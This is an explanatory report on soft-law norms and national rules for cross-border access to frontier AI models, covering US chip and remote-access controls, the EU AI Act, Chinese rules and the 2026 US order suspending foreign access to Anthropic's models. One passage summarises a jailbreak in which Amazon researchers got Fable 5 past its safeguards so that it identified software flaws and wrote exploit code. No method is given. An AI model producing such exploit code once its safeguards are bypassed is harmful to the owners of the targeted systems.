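# Non-binding international norms for cross-border access to frontier AI systems

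## What are non-binding norms, and what does access to frontier AI involve?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, develop them, and people in most countries use them. Governments have begun to restrict who abroad may use these models, under national rules that differ and sometimes conflict. One possible response is non-binding international norms, which are shared written standards of conduct that create no legal duty between those who accept them. Lawyers call such standards soft law. States already use them in fields such as bank supervision and export control, and that experience is the best guide to how they might work for cross-border access to AI. Cross-border access here means the use or testing of a model by people or bodies outside the country whose government can control its developer.

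### How a model reaches its users

Developers train a model by using thousands of specialised chips to process a very large body of text and other data, usually over weeks or months. The chips adjust a long list of numbers, called weights, until the model's output becomes useful. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Hosting means keeping the weights in a data centre and running the model there for users. A customer's computer sends a question over the internet and the data centre returns an answer, but the customer never receives the weights. The developer can end this access at any time by closing the customer's account.

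Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Nobody can take back copies of these open-weight models, so most disputes over access concern models whose developers keep the weights private.

These steps can technically take place in different countries. Training needs a lot of chips and electricity, so developers go where they can get both. They can send the finished model over a network like any other file, and may keep copies on several continents to shorten the delay for users or to comply with local data rules. The data centre often belongs to a different company, which may have its head office in yet another country. Users need only an internet connection to reach the model from abroad.

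### Four facts that a rule may turn on

Anyone who wants to restrict access must decide whether the rule depends on where the developer trained the model, where the weights are stored, where the user is, or the user's nationality (for a company, who owns it). That choice determines who the rule covers and how easily they can avoid it.

A rule based on the place of training treats a model much like exported goods. A copy of a model trained in Texas would still count as American in an Irish data centre, or anywhere else the developer moved it. If the rule depends on where the weights are stored, moving the file to another country changes which country the model is assigned to. Companies can check a user's location with fairly little effort from network addresses and billing details, but a customer can easily evade the check by using a foreign subsidiary. Nationality and ownership stay the same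 when a person or firm moves abroad, but they are much harder to verify.

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, prohibited use of its services in certain regions, but companies from those regions kept using them through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, according to its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). In September 2025 it therefore barred any firm more than 50 per cent owned by companies from unsupported regions, such as China, wherever the firm operates. An executive estimated that the change would affect revenues in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

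Nine months later the US government imposed a nationality test on Anthropic itself. On 12 June 2026 it ordered the company to suspend all access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order also covered the company's own non-citizen employees, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer. A test of location would probably have spared customers in the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that developers and their customers should now consider internal controls on users' nationality. The order's exact terms are uncertain because the government did not publish it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic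 “Export Controls Directive”* points out. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order in a letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Governments can also write rules in which the user's location hardly matters. A US rule of November 2026 on remote use of advanced chips applies to data centres anywhere in the world. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the decisive test is whether a data centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. If intermediaries are involved, the test applies to the company that benefits.

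### Customers, governments, evaluators and cyber defenders

An ordinary customer pays for answers from a finished model with the developer's safeguards in place. Other groups want a different kind of access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary by Louise Marie Hurel for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, distinguishes between access by governments, independent evaluators and cyber defenders.

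Governments want to examine models, sometimes before anyone else does. A US executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary thirty-day government preview of models above a classified threshold, before any "trusted partner" gets access. In the European Union, published legislation gives the AI Office the power to require access to models and evaluate them. Hurel considers government access neither new nor necessarily illegitimate. She thinks it matters more that outsiders can read the European criteria but not the American ones.

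Independent evaluators test a model's safety and security for people who do not want to rely on the developer's word. They may need more access than customers have, and RUSI's research found that this need grows as models become more sophisticated. Yet the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate access" without defining it.

Cyber defenders use models to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access for that purpose, and Anthropic has announced an extension to about 150 more. OpenAI has its own tiered access scheme. According to RUSI, some security researchers complain that they do not understand what type of access they have or how much testing it allows.

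Hurel objects for this reason to terms such as "trusted partner" and "preview access", which she describes as political labels used in place of technical ones. This matters for any international norm because a government could promise continued testing rights to evaluators in an allied country, keep the promise, and still cut off every bank and hospital there. The reported wording of the June order made no such distinctions and covered all access by foreign nationals.

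### How a norm differs from a treaty, a contract and a law

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, is trying to clarify what a non-binding agreement between states is. In *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, Fife (2026), the chair of its drafting committee, presented a provisional definition. It covers written agreements between states, between international organisations, or between states and international organisations. According to the text reproduced in Santalova's *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, such an agreement does not by itself create rights or duties under international law, and does not otherwise bind anyone under that law.

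That last element separates it from a treaty. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) explains that states must perform a treaty in good faith even when it conflicts with their domestic law, and that a breach gives the injured state a legal claim. Under a non-binding text, an injured state can protest and apply political pressure, but it has no legal remedy. A contract, such as a bank's subscription to an AI service, creates legal duties under a country's national law. The U.S. Coast Guard's internal instruction on international agreements, *Enclosure (1) to COMDTINST 5710.3*, uses this reliance on national law to tell contracts from treaties. National law itself applies to everyone within a state's jurisdiction, whether or not they agreed to it. It includes export controls, which require permission to send goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons.

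Whether a document is binding depends on the participants' intention, not its title, so a memorandum of understanding may turn out to be a treaty. Fife reports that an express statement of non-binding status is "normally sufficient" to show intention, but that other clauses can contradict it. Some texts deliberately combine binding and non-binding provisions. Santalova gives the example of the Yaoundé Code of Conduct on maritime security, which expressly disclaims legal force except for one provision on mutual assistance.

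Non-binding texts can still matter legally, as the Commission's special rapporteur noted in the *First report on non-legally binding international agreements* (Forteau, 2024). They can help courts interpret a treaty. A legislature can also make a non-binding text binding in its own country by writing it into national law, which is called domestic incorporation. Contracts can have a similar effect. Abbott and colleagues note that the World Bank's internal policies become legally binding once a loan agreement incorporates them.

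The Commission's definition includes agreements by ministries and state agencies, so a memorandum between two national AI institutes could qualify, but the drafters deliberately left out private entities. That exclusion matters for AI because companies hold the weights of most frontier models. An agreement between states reaches those companies only if governments act on it domestically or the companies make their own pledges, which are non-binding norms only in the wider sense of the term.

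### Obligation, precision and delegation

Dividing instruments into binding and non-binding hides many of the differences between them. Abbott and colleagues, a group of political scientists and international lawyers, instead use three scales that can vary independently. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds those who accept it. Precision is how clearly the text states what conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how far the participants let third parties interpret the rules, apply them, settle disputes or make further rules.

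The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an accord between the Eastern and Western blocs on security and cooperation, ranks low on obligation. The participants specified that nobody could register it with the United Nations as a treaty, although the Soviet Union, Switzerland and Romania objected to saying so explicitly in the text, according to *Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements*. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water ranks fairly high on precision, because a state can tell without much argument what it must not do. TRIPs, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, is an example of strong delegation, because a tribunal can rule on disputes between members.

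The table gives the position of these and two other cases on all three scales, following Abbott and colleagues.

| Instrument or body | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPs | High | High | High |
| 1963 test ban treaty | High | Fairly high | Almost none |
| Agenda 21 (1992 UN programme on environment and development) | Low | High | Moderate |
| Helsinki Final Act | Low | Moderate | Low |
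| Group of 7 | Low | Low | Low |

Agenda 21 is a useful example for anyone designing a norm on access because it shows that a non-binding norm can be precise and have an outside body oversee it. Its drafters gave it no legal force, but they wrote detailed standards and left UN agencies to carry them out.

Precision matters most where delegation is weak. When no court or agency can interpret a vague rule, the governments it is meant to govern interpret it themselves, usually in their own favour. Supplier states could defend almost any restriction under a norm to "avoid abrupt restrictions", but not under a norm to give thirty days' written notice. Precision does not guarantee restraint, however. Abbott and colleagues observe that "drive slowly" may produce slower traffic than a limit of 55 miles per hour, if drivers would normally do 50 and take "slowly" to mean 40.

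High obligation also gives less protection than it appears to. The 1963 treaty lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country", and most later arms control agreements repeat the clause. A binding treaty on AI access would very likely contain a similar one, and Washington cited national security when it cut off access in June 2026.

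The scales describe an instrument's form, not whether anyone obeys it. Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave obedience out of their definition so that researchers can study whether legal form affects compliance. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, also use the term "soft law" slightly more broadly than is common. They count an instrument as soft if it is weak on any of the scales, which would include a binding but vague treaty, while the common usage covers only standards without legal force.

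### A bank in Jakarta

Suppose a bank in Jakarta uses a frontier model to check loan documents. An American company trained the model in Texas and hosts a copy in Ireland, where the bank's computers send requests. Several governments could interrupt this service, each at a different step.

The United States can order the developer to cut off access. An order like that of June 2026 would cover the bank's Indonesian staff because of their nationality, even though the weights are in Ireland. The developer would close the account from its own offices, without Irish cooperation. If an American company also runs the data centre, the United States can put pressure on that company too. RUSI recounts that Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud operations in Europe, but this would not stop a separate developer from closing the bank's account.

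Ireland has authority over the data centre and the people who operate it, so in principle its government could order a shutdown. The effect might be brief, since the developer could serve the bank from a copy of the model in another country. Indonesia controls the other end of the connection, so it could forbid the bank to use the service or tell network operators to block it.

If the hosting moved to Jakarta, access would no longer depend on Ireland, but it would still depend on the United States. The developer would still have to agree to place its weights there. The data centre would also need advanced chips, and the US rule of November 2026 requires a licence to send them to Indonesia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exclusion for qualifying recipients with American headquarters or an American parent. Local hosting would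 therefore be easier through an American operator, which would remain under US control.

A change of ownership could end the service even if no hardware moves. If a Chinese group bought a majority stake in the bank, terms like Anthropic's would exclude the bank. If the bank's use were large enough, the November rule could also require a new authorisation for chips already running in Ireland.

Indonesia's position is the weakest of the three. Any of these governments can stop the service, but Indonesia has no legal way to make an American developer continue it. The bank may have a claim under its contract, though a government order could well excuse the developer from performing it.

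## Which national rules decide where models are trained, hosted and used?

The governments in the Jakarta example would act under rules they wrote for different purposes. The United States mostly regulates chips, the European Union regulates companies that offer models in its market, and China regulates services offered to its public. Developers add their own lists of excluded countries and owners. These rules impose restrictions but don't entitle foreign customers to use a model.

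### Chips and computing power

The United States can regulate advanced chips far beyond its borders because nearly all of them depend on American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, decides which shipments need a licence. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS tried to require licences for advanced chips worldwide through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule gave 18 favoured countries easier terms and limited how many chips many others could receive. It also restricted exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models.

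The requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, but companies never had to comply. That month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The formal repeal came only on 19 November 2026, according to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. The repeal also removed the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Apart from orders to single companies, such as the one of June 2026, Washington now relies mainly on chip controls to influence where frontier models run.

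Older chip controls stayed in force throughout. Before November 2026, they required a licence for shipments to about 40 countries and for sales worldwide to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They did not clearly address renting chips. BIS had advised for years that selling computing capacity is not an export, because the customer receives no hardware, software or technology. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly rose into the top ten importers of AI chips.

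Congress has considered closing this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licences for remote use of controlled chips as well as for shipments. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate had not passed it by late November. The bill will lapse unless the Senate passes it before the new Congress takes office in January 2027.

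The US Bureau of Industry and Security released its rule on remote use on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to foreign data centres that serve restricted companies above a threshold. Restricted companies include those from China, Macau and 21 other countries under a US arms embargo.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which BIS calculates from a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. According to National Law Review, that equals 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or five racks of a newer model. This is far less computing power than companies use to train frontier models, and less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let one customer receive each year without a licence.

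Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between sites, because BIS counts linked data centres together. Computing power also counts if a customer from an unrestricted country uses it to train models for a Chinese company or to supply models to one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). An ordinary AI service run from Ireland or Singapore could therefore fall under the rule if its Chinese customers used enough computing power.

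Chip sellers have to find out who these customers are, and BIS expects them to obtain the results of the data centre's own customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the data centre refuses or is unable to provide them, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use. Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the threshold must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date.

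BIS also claims that part of this was already illegal, because a 2023 rule required a licence if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It has told companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Nvidia has warned its clients that at least 51 per cent of their customers should come from outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers*. That advice may fit the 2023 rule, but it does not fit the new one, because Chinese companies using 49 per cent of a data centre's capacity would exceed the new threshold once the centre had about 1,550 H100 chips.

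Published summaries of the November rule differ, partly because its two main licence requirements have different exemptions. The requirement for data centres applies worldwide, with no exemption for American operators (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). It exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

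The other requirement covers all shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for. American recipients are exempt only if BIS receives monthly reports. WilmerHale says the supplier must file these reports, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) assigns them to the recipient. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exemption only for transactions between preapproved entities. WilmerHale and Katten do not mention it.

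An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one to rent more than the threshold amount to a Chinese customer there. The rule does not require a licence to rent the same amount from a data centre in Virginia, because chips installed in the United States have not been exported. This gives Chinese customers and their suppliers a reason to move the work to the United States, where US authorities can monitor it more easily.

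It is unclear how long the rule will last in this form. WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of it, and BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. BIS also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027. Congress may tighten the controls instead. By 1 December, members of both parties were pushing for stricter ones in the annual defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

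The decision also puts pressure on other governments, which had no formal part in it. The Commerce Department plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or by blacklisting companies, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister had announced in the same month that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

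### Data centres at home and abroad

Many governments want certain data to stay in their own country, a policy called data localisation. This affects where models are hosted because a model has to receive a customer's data before it can answer. The effect depends on whether the law restricts storage or processing. Since 2018, for example, the Reserve Bank of India has required payment companies to store their payment data only in India. They may process a payment abroad, but they must delete the foreign copy and return the data to India within a day. An Indian payment company could probably still use a model hosted in Ireland if the developer kept no records of the data. If India also banned foreign processing, the developer would have to host a copy of the model in India or lose the customer.

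On 20 November 2026, one day after the chip rule took effect, President Trump announced that his administration would not allow American companies to build data centres in other countries. In the same remarks, he said that they could do so but would pay "a tremendous tax" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He argued that China would otherwise take all the data centres, and said that one planned in Finland would not go ahead. He also admitted that he had not yet told his own officials about the idea.

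A company could comply with both a US tax and a foreign localisation law by paying the tax, and would probably pass the cost on to its foreign customers. Under a US ban, it would have to leave the foreign country or rent space from a local operator. Even renting might not be allowed, since Trump spoke of building data centres and did not say whether he also meant using other companies' buildings.

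No such policy exists so far, and Fakti.bg's *Trump threatens ‘huge tax’ on data centers abroad* describes the announcement as a political threat, not an enacted tax. Only Congress can impose a federal tax, and the Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Trump could try to use existing presidential powers instead, but he did not name any, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026).

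The threat also conflicts with the chip rule. By exempting American recipients, the rule encourages Indonesia and the other four countries to rely on American data centres, which the president wants to tax or forbid. A government deciding whether to let an American company host its public services cannot tell which policy will prevail.

### Models and their users

Under Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, the Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, regardless of where the provider is based, where it trained the model or where it keeps the weights. Article 2 also covers providers and business users outside the EU if people use their AI systems' output inside it. The Act exempts, among other things, systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and research and testing before a model reaches the market.

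The European Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. Under Article 91, it can demand the technical documents that providers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, or if it wants to investigate a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It may request access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code, and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can also require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

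These powers are considerable, but they depend on the provider choosing to do business in Europe. The Commission can inspect a model that a company offers there but cannot make the company offer it, so the Act does not help a European bank that an American developer has cut off. The exception for research and testing also leaves the Commission with little power over a model released only in the United States.

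China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company that develops a model without offering it to that public. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The measures also allow the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, to have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

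Different Chinese laws govern foreign access to Chinese models. China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export without a licence, and in 2020 it added certain AI technologies, including some for interactive interfaces and personalised recommendations. Those entries are older than today's chatbots, so it is unclear whether they cover the weights of a frontier model. Beijing could clarify or extend the entries if it decided to keep its best models at home. This would affect only future models, because foreign users would keep the weights that Chinese developers have already published.

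Chinese law can also expose companies to lawsuits for obeying American rules. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese companies sue those who help carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them. A data centre in Singapore that dropped a Chinese customer because BIS refused a licence might be sued if it also did business in China. The outcome would depend on whether a Chinese court considered the American rule discriminatory.

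Developers' own bans are often stricter than the law. OpenAI publishes a list of the countries where it offers its models, and in July 2024 it began to block API requests from other places, including China. Anthropic's rule on majority ownership, described earlier, applies however little a customer uses its models. A Chinese-owned shipping office with twenty employees in Singapore would use far too little computing power for the November rule to affect it, but Anthropic's terms exclude it. Anthropic adopted those terms without needing any government's approval and can change them the same way.

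| Rule | Country | What it restricts | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre licence, November 2026 | United States | Advanced chips for foreign data centres that provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to restricted companies | Chip sellers and data-centre operators worldwide, including American ones |
| Five-country licence, November 2026 | United States | All shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Suppliers and recipients, except recipients with American headquarters or an American parent |
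| Payment data rule, 2018 | India | Storage of payment data abroad | Payment companies that operate in India |
| AI Act, Articles 2, 91 and 92 | European Union | Models on the EU market | Providers of those models, wherever they are based |
| Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 | China | AI services for the public in mainland China | Companies that offer them, including foreign ones |
| Technology export catalogue | China | Exports of certain AI technologies | Exporters in China |
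| Anthropic's ownership rule, 2025 | None (company terms) | Use of Claude models | Firms more than 50 per cent owned by companies from unsupported regions |

### When European and American orders conflict

Companies can obey most of these rules together, though at some cost. A developer can register in China, answer the Commission's questions and check its customers' ownership for BIS. The rules conflict when one government requires what another forbids.

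Suppose an American developer offers a frontier model in the EU, and the AI Office suspects that it has a dangerous weakness. The Office demands documents under Article 91, finds them insufficient, and requests the source code under Article 92, meaning the programs that train and run the model. Suppose also that the US government has barred anyone from showing this code to a foreign national without a licence. Customers in Europe can continue to use the model because they never see the code, but the officials who want to inspect it are EU citizens, and the US government refuses the licence.

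If the developer shows them the code, it breaks American export-control law. Wilful violations can bring fines of up to $1 million each and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. If it refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The AI Act does not list obedience to a foreign government as a defence, although the Commission may decide not to fine the developer, and any fine must be proportionate.

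The two governments could resolve this fairly easily. Washington could still license the inspection, or the Commission could appoint an American citizen as its independent expert, who would read the code in the United States and send the Commission only the conclusions. The Commission might well refuse the second option, because it would let American law determine who carries out a European inspection.

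The developer cannot choose either solution alone, but it can take the model off the EU market. That would prevent further disputes but might not protect it from a fine for having refused. If it has to break one of the two laws, it will probably break the European one, because its managers risk prison in the United States, while in Europe the only risk is a fine for the company. If it then withdraws the model, European customers will lose a service that both governments had been willing to let them use.

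## What happens when a supplier country withdraws access?

In 2026 the United States twice restricted foreign access to American frontier models at short notice. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models. The company switched the models off for everyone, and the department lifted the order after 18 days. In September the White House asked developers to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, until US agencies had examined them. The request was not binding, but it displaced a voluntary testing arrangement that had worked since 2023.

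### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners in Project Glasswing could use it, to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

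The government therefore had reason to worry when it learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anyone who removed the safeguards completely would have had something close to Mythos 5. The Amazon method achieved much less. It led Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested, including several less capable ones, could write the same code.

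The administration held that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously after Amazon raised concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He said such evaluations were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The letter to Anthropic did not detail the concern, so most of what outsiders know about the flaw comes from the company.

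Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security, his department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. The government did not publish this letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The letter required a licence to send either model to any country or release it to any "foreign person". That term excludes lawful residents of the United States, so a French engineer with permanent residence in California could legally have kept her access.

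Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers that Lutnick claimed. The Export Control Reform Act lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A BIS regulation lets it require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern about military intelligence a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using the regulation to restrict every foreigner in every country.

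It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. The user never receives the weights, and BIS's advice that renting out computing capacity is not an export had applied to remote use of software as well. Commerce's best reply is probably that some of a model's abilities can be transferred without its weights through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay disputes this argument because export rules let foreigners in the United States receive the runnable version of a program, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

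Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, but the department lifted it a week later, so a court may never settle the question.

### Why every customer lost access

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, while Anthropic says that the order took effect immediately. Either way, the company would not have had time to check its users' nationalities, and it had no reliable way to do so. That evening it asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC.

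Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. With this data, it might be able to obey a similar order without cutting off Americans. American customers would then have less reason to complain, so foreign users would lose the accidental protection those complaints provide.

Restricting access by nationality is a poor way to address a jailbreak, because a criminal in Ohio can use the same method as one in Moscow. But export-control law gave Lutnick power only over foreign destinations and foreign people, and he had no comparable power to stop Americans from using a commercial model. Ten days earlier, the president had signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI releases.

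### How the models came back

Anthropic chose to negotiate. Its technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The company then trained a new classifier, an automated filter for dangerous requests. The classifier blocked the Amazon method in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked harmless programming work more often. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. If so, it is harder to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide ban.

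Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work with the government's evaluators, and computing power for its research. The promises were voluntary, but Anthropic made them while its best products required a licence.

On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The list included major US companies and government agencies, according to Tech Policy Press. Axios reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He kept the restrictions on Fable 5.

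The US government withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Other developers could not tell from his post what they would have to do to avoid the same controls.

On the day the controls ended, Anthropic said it had restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government about its other partners, including foreign ones. The company no longer needed a licence to give those partners access, so it was apparently seeking consent the law did not require.

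### What users and governments abroad did

The order interrupted defensive work in the countries whose governments were most likely to help the United States against hackers. About 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries had been using Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure such as energy, water and health systems, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. The countries included France, Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. More than 120 cybersecurity specialists signed an open letter to the Commerce Department opposing the order.

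Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). The European Commission called security a shared concern and warned against measures that discriminate against partners, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting. A group of British companies, including the arms maker BAE Systems, announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model.

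Some of this was planned before the order. The Commission had presented its plans for technological sovereignty in early June, and Canada had already announced a scheme to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. The order gave these governments a better argument for spending the money.

Five Democratic US senators warned the administration on 3 August that customers would turn to China instead (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They wrote that the share price of one blacklisted Chinese developer had roughly doubled after the June order. This may show what investors expected, but it does not show that any customer switched. The senators' broader point is more convincing, because a company that cannot predict whether its model will work next month has a reason to keep a second supplier, and Chinese open-weight models are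 cheap and nobody can withdraw them.

### What the G7 discussed at Evian

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both models were offline. French President Emmanuel Macron said publicly that he had urged the United States not to keep cutting-edge AI to itself, according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He welcomed US officials' taking the dangers seriously, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist". He also argued that American companies would lose value if Washington could switch off their products overnight.

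Reuters reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, carried by Japan Today, that G7 leaders had discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models. The partners could be countries or companies, and would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences. Clubic, citing three diplomatic sources quoted by Reuters, says several delegations raised the idea with Lutnick around the opening dinner.

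Much less is known about how the scheme would have worked. A diplomat told Bloomberg that the G7 was discussing a proposal for formal vetting, in which partners would have to show they posed no risk to national security. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يبحث عن طريقة لتجاوز حظر ترامب على نماذج «أنثروبيك»* relays this account. The account comes from one unnamed person who knew Macron's intentions, and Macron had an interest in making the idea look far along.

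RUSI says the leaders did not discuss the June order at all. That is hard to reconcile with Macron's own remarks, though he may have raised the subject with Trump outside the formal sessions. The leaders' joint statement promised closer coordination on advanced AI and asked officials to study its effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs. Clubic reports that the summit ended without an agreement on access. On balance, the evidence suggests that there were serious talks about trusted partners but no agreed text.

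Macron expected progress within weeks. The first "trusted partners" that Lutnick approved, nine days after the summit, were American organisations.

### A voluntary preview backed by export controls

The phrase "trusted partners" also appears in Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, before either model came out (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order provides for the voluntary thirty-day government preview and leaves agencies to design the framework for it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers and the government then choose the trusted partners together.

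The order does not specify whether a partner can be foreign. It mentions only the aims of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. It also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a hospital in an allied country that was removed from a list could not rely on the order in court.

In late June, before the framework was ready, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*.

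In July CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for their cyber programmes' partner lists, which the companies had previously drawn up themselves. A White House official replied that the government does not approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

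Kessler's testimony that month makes the second claim hard to accept. A congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward if the framework was voluntary. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a model whose developer ignored the order's procedure, and that the industry now knew this. Developers may still refuse to come forward, but they would do so knowing what happened to Anthropic.

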